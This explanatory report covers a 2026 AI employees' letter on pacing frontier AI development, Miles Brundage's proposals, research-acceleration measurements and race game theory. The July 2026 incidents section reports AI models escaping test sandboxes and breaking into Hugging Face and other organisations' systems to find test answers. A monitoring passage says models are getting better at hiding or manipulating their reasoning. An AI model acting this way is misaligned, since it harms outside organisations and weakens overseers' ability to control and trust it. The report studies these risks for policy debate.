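# Miles Brundage's call for brakes on the AI race

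## The article, its author and the letter behind it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each tries to release stronger models before its competitors do. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people working at such companies said publicly that this race might have to slow down and that nobody yet had the tools to slow it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI almost two years earlier, then wrote an opinion article for The Guardian on what the companies themselves could do to prepare.

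The Russian business news agency Prime summarised that article on 21 August 2026. The headline of ПРАЙМ's *Нам нужны тормоза* (2026) means "We need brakes", and Prime presents the piece as a former OpenAI insider's view of how to slow the AI race. Prime credits The Guardian and names Brundage as the article's author. It did not interview him, though the piece reads a little like an interview because it quotes several of his sentences. Prime gives those sentences in Russian translation, so translating them back into English conveys their sense but not necessarily his exact words. The same caution applies to the headline.

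### What Prime reported

Prime's summary opens with a serious error. It says that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to "speed up" the technology, citing the risk that AI might get out of control. That request makes little sense given the risk, and a few lines later Prime describes the employees' recommendation as brakes on automated AI development. The employees wanted help building tools to "pace" AI development, that is, to hold it to a chosen speed. A translator probably misread the verb. Prime also writes that companies should prepare for a slowdown "of the market", although the proposals concern the development of AI and not its sales.

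According to Prime, Brundage names four things the companies could do. They could invite independent auditors to examine their safety practices, with the deep and frequent access that a nuclear safety inspector has. They could participate actively in groups where competitors already discuss safety, such as the industry association Frontier Model Forum, and create new ones. They could invest in verification technology that can prove, for instance, that a set of chips is only running existing AI systems and not training new ones. And they could push for legislation that strengthens the incentives for safety, security and outside oversight.

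A company could begin all four steps while still training models as fast as it can. The steps would make it easier for companies to agree on a slowdown later and to trust each other to keep to it.

### Miles Brundage

Brundage trained in technology policy, with a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University. He worked for a time at the US Department of Energy and was a researcher at Oxford before joining OpenAI. He writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he spent over six years at the company; Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, rounds this to seven. He started as a research scientist on the policy team, later headed policy research, and ended as senior adviser for "AGI readiness". In that role he advised executives and the board on how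 prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-like abilities in all areas.

Two parts of that work bear on his later argument. His teams started OpenAI's programme of external red teaming, in which outside specialists probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They also led work on the company's first several system cards. In a system card, a developer publishes what a model can do, what risks the developer found and what it did to reduce them. (Prime also gets this wrong, saying that system cards describe measures to reduce the *safety* of AI systems.) System cards have since become common in the industry, but as Kahn points out, customers and governments have to trust what companies report about their own tests.

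Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and left two days later. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish. His own account is milder. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies on them, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be, and to appear, less biased than a company employee can be. Answering his own question about how ready everyone was for AGI, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready in 2024 was different from being on track to be unready when it mattered.

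That farewell post already contains much of the 2026 argument. Brundage wrote that companies cut corners on safety partly because each assumes the others will and cannot see whether they do. He wanted to find ways for a company to prove it was behaving safely without revealing its secrets, and noted that the same difficulty is a major barrier to arms control agreements.

In 2025 he co-founded a nonprofit to work on this, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly on 15 January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make independent auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an audit firm. At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include an insurer, the AI Underwriting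 Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the firms that have offered it free use of their models. Brundage knows the companies from the inside and has no audits to sell them, but he writes about audits as an advocate, because his institute exists to promote the first of his four proposals.

Brundage is also a non-resident senior fellow at the think tank IFP and advises the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to *Miles Brundage*, his profile on IFP's website.

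### The employees' letter

Employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that Prime misreported, on Tuesday 28 July. It contains two paragraphs of reasons and one request.

The signatories begin with automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and train their successors. The leading companies believe they could be close to it. Nobody can predict exactly how much it would speed up progress, but the signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control them. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. So the signatories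 ask the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) also notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This narrowness helps explain who was willing to sign. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the drafters' most important choice was to separate preparing for an intervention from calling for one, because people could then sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act.

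The signatories' comments show that they differ on slowing down. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, called the race "deadly" and wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow it. Their colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That may well be true of most of them, but clearly not of all. The number of signatures shows how many insiders think a means of slowing down should exist, but it is poor evidence of how many would use it today.

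Some critics wanted a blunter letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the drafters understated the danger. Their first sentence describes a better future that is "not guaranteed", which he finds a strange way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures.

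The count rose quickly. An early copy of the statement carried 1,171 names, and by the day after publication there were 1,224. On the evening of 28 July Andrew Trask counted the signatories from the three largest groups and divided by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
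| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because the employee counts come from LinkedIn. The Google row is the least reliable, because Mowshowitz reads its employee figure as DeepMind's alone, while some signatories list their employer simply as Google. Still, Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, though roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening.

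The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, John Schulman. In Mowshowitz's view, the conspicuous absence was SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

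The statement had the support of management as well as staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By 12 September the four biggest AI companies had gone further and endorsed a slower pace for their own models, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

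### The incidents of July 2026

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services in the same episode, and that it had found a few more accounts that models had entered during other tests. The models compromised the platform itself only at Hugging Face.

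Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and then saw it take a series of unauthorised actions.

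Press counts of the companies affected vary. Axios reported at least two in the OpenAI case, while Prime reported Hugging Face and at least three other services. By OpenAI's own figures, the total is Hugging Face and four other services, with its models entering one account on each of the four. Prime also says the episode happened "just a few days ago", which fits the letter of 28 July but not an article dated 21 August. It adds that Anthropic's models "spread" during testing, but Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of its three incidents.

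These incidents all happened in tests of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Both companies concluded that the models had been pursuing the goal of the test, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents therefore bear on a basic part of the signatories' worry, whether developers can control the systems they already have. They are not evidence that AI research is about to escape human control. Anthropic took months to find out what its models had done. At OpenAI, Altman temporarily halted model training because of the breach.

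### Pacing, a pause and a prohibition

The signatories chose the word "pace" with some care, because earlier campaigns had asked for more drastic measures. Pacing means deliberately keeping progress slower than it could be, without stopping it. A pause halts a defined activity for a set time or until a condition is met.

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. Its 31,810 signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Work on other AI could continue. Unlike that letter, *Pacing the Frontier* does not demand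 immediate action, define a threshold or set a minimum length for a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It has no end date and might never be lifted. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

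Anthropic had moved part of the way towards supporting a pause before its employees signed the 2026 letter. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, on the prospect of AI systems that design and develop their own successors without human help. The company wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", aLine quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reported that the company wanted the mechanism for a slowdown or pause to be coordinated and verifiable, and planned to discuss it with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies.

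Fortune (2026) described this as advocating a pause, which is a little too strong, since Anthropic asked for the ability to pause but did not offer to stop. It also set the demanding condition that several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to "agree to stop under the same conditions".

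## What would be slowed, and what the extra time is for

*Pacing the Frontier* singles out the use of AI to do AI research because each better model can help researchers finish the next one sooner, which then speeds up their work again. Pacing would slow this cycle by having AI companies limit how fast their strongest models improve. Businesses could keep adopting chatbots and coding tools.

### The loop and its bottlenecks

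A company can make a stronger model by training it with more computing power (compute) or by finding a method that gets more out of the same compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall progress as the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A method that reaches the same result with half the compute is a multiplier of two. Researchers find multipliers by having ideas, writing code to test them and running experiments, which also need compute. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, add labour to this process but not chips.

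Progress may not speed up as much as researchers do. If agents instantly finished half of a researcher's work, the other half would take as long as before, so the researcher would be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, according to *Research acceleration*, its report of 6 September 2026 on its own use of agents. Compute may also matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments take time too, and a training run that takes three weeks on the available chips will take that long no matter who wrote the code. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work than the last.

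Human judgement is another bottleneck for now. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects that doubts about whether developers can monitor their models will increasingly hold back progress. Unlike a chip shortage, these doubts slow a company only if its managers or a government act on them.

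### How fast research is speeding up

The most detailed measurement comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

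METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress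 on messier work may be slower.

The acceleration is clear only in models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit steady progress with a single jump at the model Claude Mythos. The internal models rule out that explanation. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the full form of the loop, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

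AI's share of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis as well.

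Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If agents make researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and this research compute is separate from the compute that trains the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

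Quadrupling labour would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast if research compute stayed the same, and four times as fast if compute also quadrupled. Once Tadepalli counts the likely growth in research compute, AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration. This would make research compute a better place for a brake, but it would not make the loop harmless, because the extra compute is a response to more productive researchers.

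Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion from its figure. She reasons that if the pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, compute multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, roughly four to nine times. Several months of fast progress have also used up easy discoveries, so she raises her estimate to about ten times, as if a researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic employees informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it would be lower if it included the extra research compute that Tadepalli counts.

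OpenAI's September report contains quite different numbers. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, their total running time was less than the humans'. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also found that researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since January 2025, though it notes that its compute had grown a lot too. Over the previous six months, humans stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

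According to OpenAI's second report under the main title *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks of writing code for inference, the running of finished models (also reported in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The median researcher's daily use of agents roughly quadrupled in about two months, from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. This increase is better evidence of researchers' reliance on agents than of faster research.

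In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work, which is probably harder, will be as easy to hand over to Claude as the first 26% was.

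Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less sure. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to an interview reported by The News International.

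These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly measure different things. OpenAI's agent-workdays and spending measure what goes into research. Its success rates, and Anthropic's 26%, measure how much of the work agents can do. Only the METR and Google DeepMind indexes measure what comes out. Those two do disagree, but they cover different companies. Anthropic may be further along, or its earlier scores may make its progress look faster than it was. If compute and human judgement are limiting the loop, one would also expect a large rise in agent work to come with only a modest rise in progress.

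Anthropic's own threshold for this is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. The company agreed in an amended stock market filing of 10 November, though it cited its expectations rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

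### Where a brake could act

A frontier model passes through several stages before the public sees it, and a brake could act at any of them.

Training is the earliest stage that could be slowed. Governments or companies could limit how much compute goes into one model or into training as a whole. Large amounts of compute are comparatively easy to find and count because the chips come from a few suppliers. But under a limit on training, researchers could still use finished models to look for better methods. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much effective compute after three years. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees this as a major weakness. Progress in algorithms is harder to monitor than chips, and it makes any compute that escapes the limit increasingly powerful.

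A limit on one model can also shift work to other models. OpenAI gave an unusually clear example in September. On 20 July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. On 7 August it added security restrictions for the model Astra because of early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total compute for those workloads fell by only about 2%. The restrictions did not fail, because they were meant to protect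 against one model, not to slow research. But a company that wanted to pace research would have to decide what all its chips may be used for, including those that a restriction frees up.

A brake on the use of unreleased models in research would act on the loop more directly. A company could keep a new model from working on its successor until the model had passed certain tests, or cap the compute that people and agents may spend on experiments. Researchers could still use released models and their own ideas. It would be harder to decide which work the rule should cover. OpenAI sorts its agents' research work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and the use of agents grew in every category between January and August. A ban might or might not cover a repair to a training system, depending on who wrote the rule. Safety research would be especially hard to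 classify. Pachocki says that work on alignment (getting models to do what people would want) has usually gone together with work on capabilities. For example, human feedback training was crucial for the first AI assistants and is also an alignment method.

Deployment inside the company covers more than research, since an unreleased model might also write ordinary software, run internal systems or read company data. Limits on where the model runs and what it can reach would reduce the damage it could do there, and would slow research to the extent that researchers lost access. But training and testing could continue, which leaves a considerable gap. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so a rule covering only internal use after testing would not have stopped them.

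The last stage is public release. Delaying it gives outside testers and computer security teams more time, and keeps a dangerous model out of criminals' hands for longer. Delay alone doesn't stop the company from using the model to build the next one, and it could even widen the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows about. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes that the US government build on its existing monitoring of releases. That may give officials useful experience and contacts, but most automated AI development happens before release, so they would have to look much earlier to slow the loop.

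### What a doubling does to safety work

METR's estimate of a doubling means that six months now produce roughly as much progress as a year used to. If a company used to take a year to develop each generation of models, safety work that has not sped up would now have only six months per generation. The table shows this for METR's central estimate and for the lower and higher figures that would not surprise METR.

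| Speed of progress compared with before | Progress in six months, in months at the old speed | Months per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 times | 12 | 6 |
| 3 times | 18 | 4 |

Suppose also that the company's safety staff need nine months to understand a generation and build safeguards for it. At the old speed they would finish with three months to spare. At double speed the next generation would arrive when they had done two thirds of the work. After two years and four generations, they would have had 24 months to do 36 months of work, so they would be a year behind.

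A single six-month pause would let the safety staff catch up on half of their backlog, but they would start falling behind again as soon as it ended. If the company instead paced its releases at one generation every nine months, about a third faster than at the old speed, the staff would stop falling further behind. They could also keep up at full speed if agents made the staff's work one and a half times as fast, since nine months' work would then take six.

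The right speed depends on how much AI helps safety research compared with other AI research. AI agents can write tests and search records of a model's behaviour. They can do much less to speed up legislation, or software updates at the many hospitals and power companies that need them.

### What the extra time could buy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in his essay, argues that advanced AI will be safe only if three things keep up with the danger. Developers have to learn how to build each new level of AI safely, and they have to be able to estimate and forecast the risks. Someone also has to be able to hold back development when safety requires it, which he calls capability restraint. Restraint is important because learning to build each level safely takes time. AI systems may eventually do most of the alignment research, which Carlsmith considers one of the best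 reasons for hope, but even they would need enough time before the next generation arrived.

He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Someone can reasonably deny that AI might kill or disempower humanity. But someone who accepts that it might, and that survival could sometimes require a substantial slowdown, has no good answer for those cases if they reject any slowdown. Their position in those cases, in Carlsmith's words, is "then our plan is to die". His argument supports having brakes available more strongly than using them today, because nobody yet knows whether we are in one of those cases.

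Monitoring is perhaps the clearest example of work that needs time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to train the steps themselves, so that training doesn't directly reward a model for hiding bad intentions in them and the company can read them for signs of trouble. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything out. He hopes researchers can improve the method or combine it with monitors that look inside the network, but OpenAI has not yet solved the problem.

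Extra time would also help with alignment. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doubts that progress on alignment will necessarily outpace the growth in abilities. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes says researchers can check whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Defenders could use the time to fix computer systems before attackers get equally strong models. The public could also have a say. OpenAI wrote in September that whether and how to proceed with self-improving AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Voters and legislators need months or years to learn about a technology and debate it, and AI agents are unlikely to shorten that much.

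A slowdown would waste much of the extra time if it stopped safety researchers from using strong models, or if companies moved their safety staff to other work. Extra time may be worth more now than it used to be. A commenter called Nick, whom thezvi quotes, once saw no point in slowing down because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an early model, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much agents sped up the best researchers in alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), Nick now thinks that six extra months could decide the outcome. Agents also speed up the race, so this argument works only if companies put enough of them on safety.

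Carlsmith also asks how a slowdown would end. He calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Red-lighting is simpler, because inspectors need only confirm that certain work has stopped. Green-lighting requires somebody to set a standard, test models against it and earn the trust of everyone whose work is on hold. Between countries, this could require sharing algorithms and other secrets, which many governments and companies would refuse to do. Negotiators could begin with a halt and decide later how to approve further steps, but they will need to decide soon if some of the banned work continues or the halt cannot last long. Pacing has this problem from the first day, because it allows some progress and somebody has to choose how much.

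### The case against slowing down

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection, for instance against engineered pathogens. If a company slows down and attackers do not, the defenders may have the weaker models. Kahn calls this circular, since the remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI. It is not entirely circular, because somebody else may build the dangerous models anyway. But the argument works only if the defenders' own models are reliable, which Pachocki doubts. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He also warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness, and hopes that voluntary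 slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that Pachocki's essay came out three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A company could act on his argument by putting its existing models to work for defenders while training the next ones more slowly, though this would help less if its rivals kept going at full speed.

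Delay does harm even if nobody attacks anyone. Pachocki expects aligned AI to help develop new therapies and bring broad material abundance, and people who are ill now would suffer if those therapies came later. Delay also gives up more progress when research is faster. At double speed, a six-month halt loses what used to be a year of progress. Carlsmith accepts these losses but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would still use a good deal of restraint as AI approached transformative power. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is and how much the extra time would reduce it, and there is no agreement on either. Well-chosen limits can reduce the harm from delay. Thezvi wants the letter's supporters not to hinder the spread of existing AI, including its use in drug discovery and autonomous vehicles. A medical researcher could then keep using today's models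 and would miss only the improvements that pacing postponed.

A slowdown could also end in a sudden jump. During a halt in large training runs, chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. If the halt ended suddenly, companies could use several years of accumulated improvements in a single generation of models. Carlsmith worries that society would not have adapted to so much progress. The risk is greatest if the brake restricts only training and ends suddenly. Companies could reduce it by raising the limits in steps. Pacing also has an advantage over a full halt because people continue to get some experience with stronger models. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that any agreement should specify what companies may do with idle chips. They might run existing models for customers or safety tests, and save less for a later burst.

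Carlsmith worries most about who would gain power if AI development were restrained. An international body that decided who could build advanced AI, and did some of the safety research itself, might concentrate enormous control. The same could happen if governments restricted development to a few trusted companies. An agreement could also give an advantage to authoritarian governments that followed it less strictly. Despite these dangers, Carlsmith still wants people to try hard to make restraint possible. Racing without brakes also concentrates power. Pachocki warns of a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. Slowing only public release would make that worse, since the companies would keep their strongest models for themselves. Independent inspection and clear limits on the inspectors' authority would help, though they would also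 make an agreement slower and harder to negotiate.

Nate Soares has the opposite complaint, that pacing is too modest a request. In his clause-by-clause criticism of the July letter, he objects to the word "pace" and to the measures the signatories would use the time for. He does not believe human security measures could contain AI systems that were seriously improving themselves, and he cannot see how stronger oversight would solve the problem. He says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it. He would have preferred the signatories to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

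Thezvi agrees with that wording, but reads the security measures as necessary steps that the signatories don't claim are sufficient. This reading doesn't answer Soares's main point. If no safety method will work in time, halving the speed of research only postpones the disaster, and the companies would have to stop at some point before it. If the methods need a few more years, as Pachocki seems to hope, pacing could be enough. Either approach would need a mechanism to make competing companies hold back together, which no company can build alone.

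## Why a company does not slow down alone

The employees who signed the July letter wrote that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure does not always stop a company from going first. OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer of 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. But these delays lasted weeks, and both companies went on releasing stronger models. Whether a company slows down for longer depends on what it expects to lose by going first and on what it thinks its rivals will do.

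### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

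The 4 assumes that the lone racer gets to enjoy its victory. A company that skipped safety work to win might cause a disaster, or lose its customers after a smaller accident. Suppose winning an unsafe race is therefore worth only 2:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice, and once both have slowed, neither gains by speeding up again. This is an assurance game, and its outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is therefore better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always one more than slowing, even if A is certain that B will slow.

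Auditing and verification can therefore do much more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, an inspector who raises A's confidence that B will slow down from 40% to 90% changes what A should do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector only tells A that it could win by racing, so inspection needs consequences. A fine worth more than 1 would be enough if inspectors caught every racer. B could also threaten to race as soon as it found A cheating. A would then get 4 until B found out and 1 afterwards, which averages less than 3 if B finds out within the first two thirds of the period. Quick detection can thus make slowing worthwhile even for a company willing to cheat.

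Trust is harder with more companies. If any one of three rivals could spoil the slowdown by racing, a company would need to be almost 80% sure that each of them wouldn't race, assuming they decide independently.

Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how bad they consider a catastrophe. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. As an illustration, suppose the lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma runs a 10% risk of disaster. If it values disaster at 0, the same as losing the race, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.6 and racing is still the better choice. If it values disaster at −10, its expected payoff falls to 2.6 and it should slow down if its rival does. Two executives who agree on the odds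 could therefore disagree on whether to slow down, if only one of them considers extinction worse than losing the race.

### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

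If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, n teams settle on

s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are only two teams and they halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

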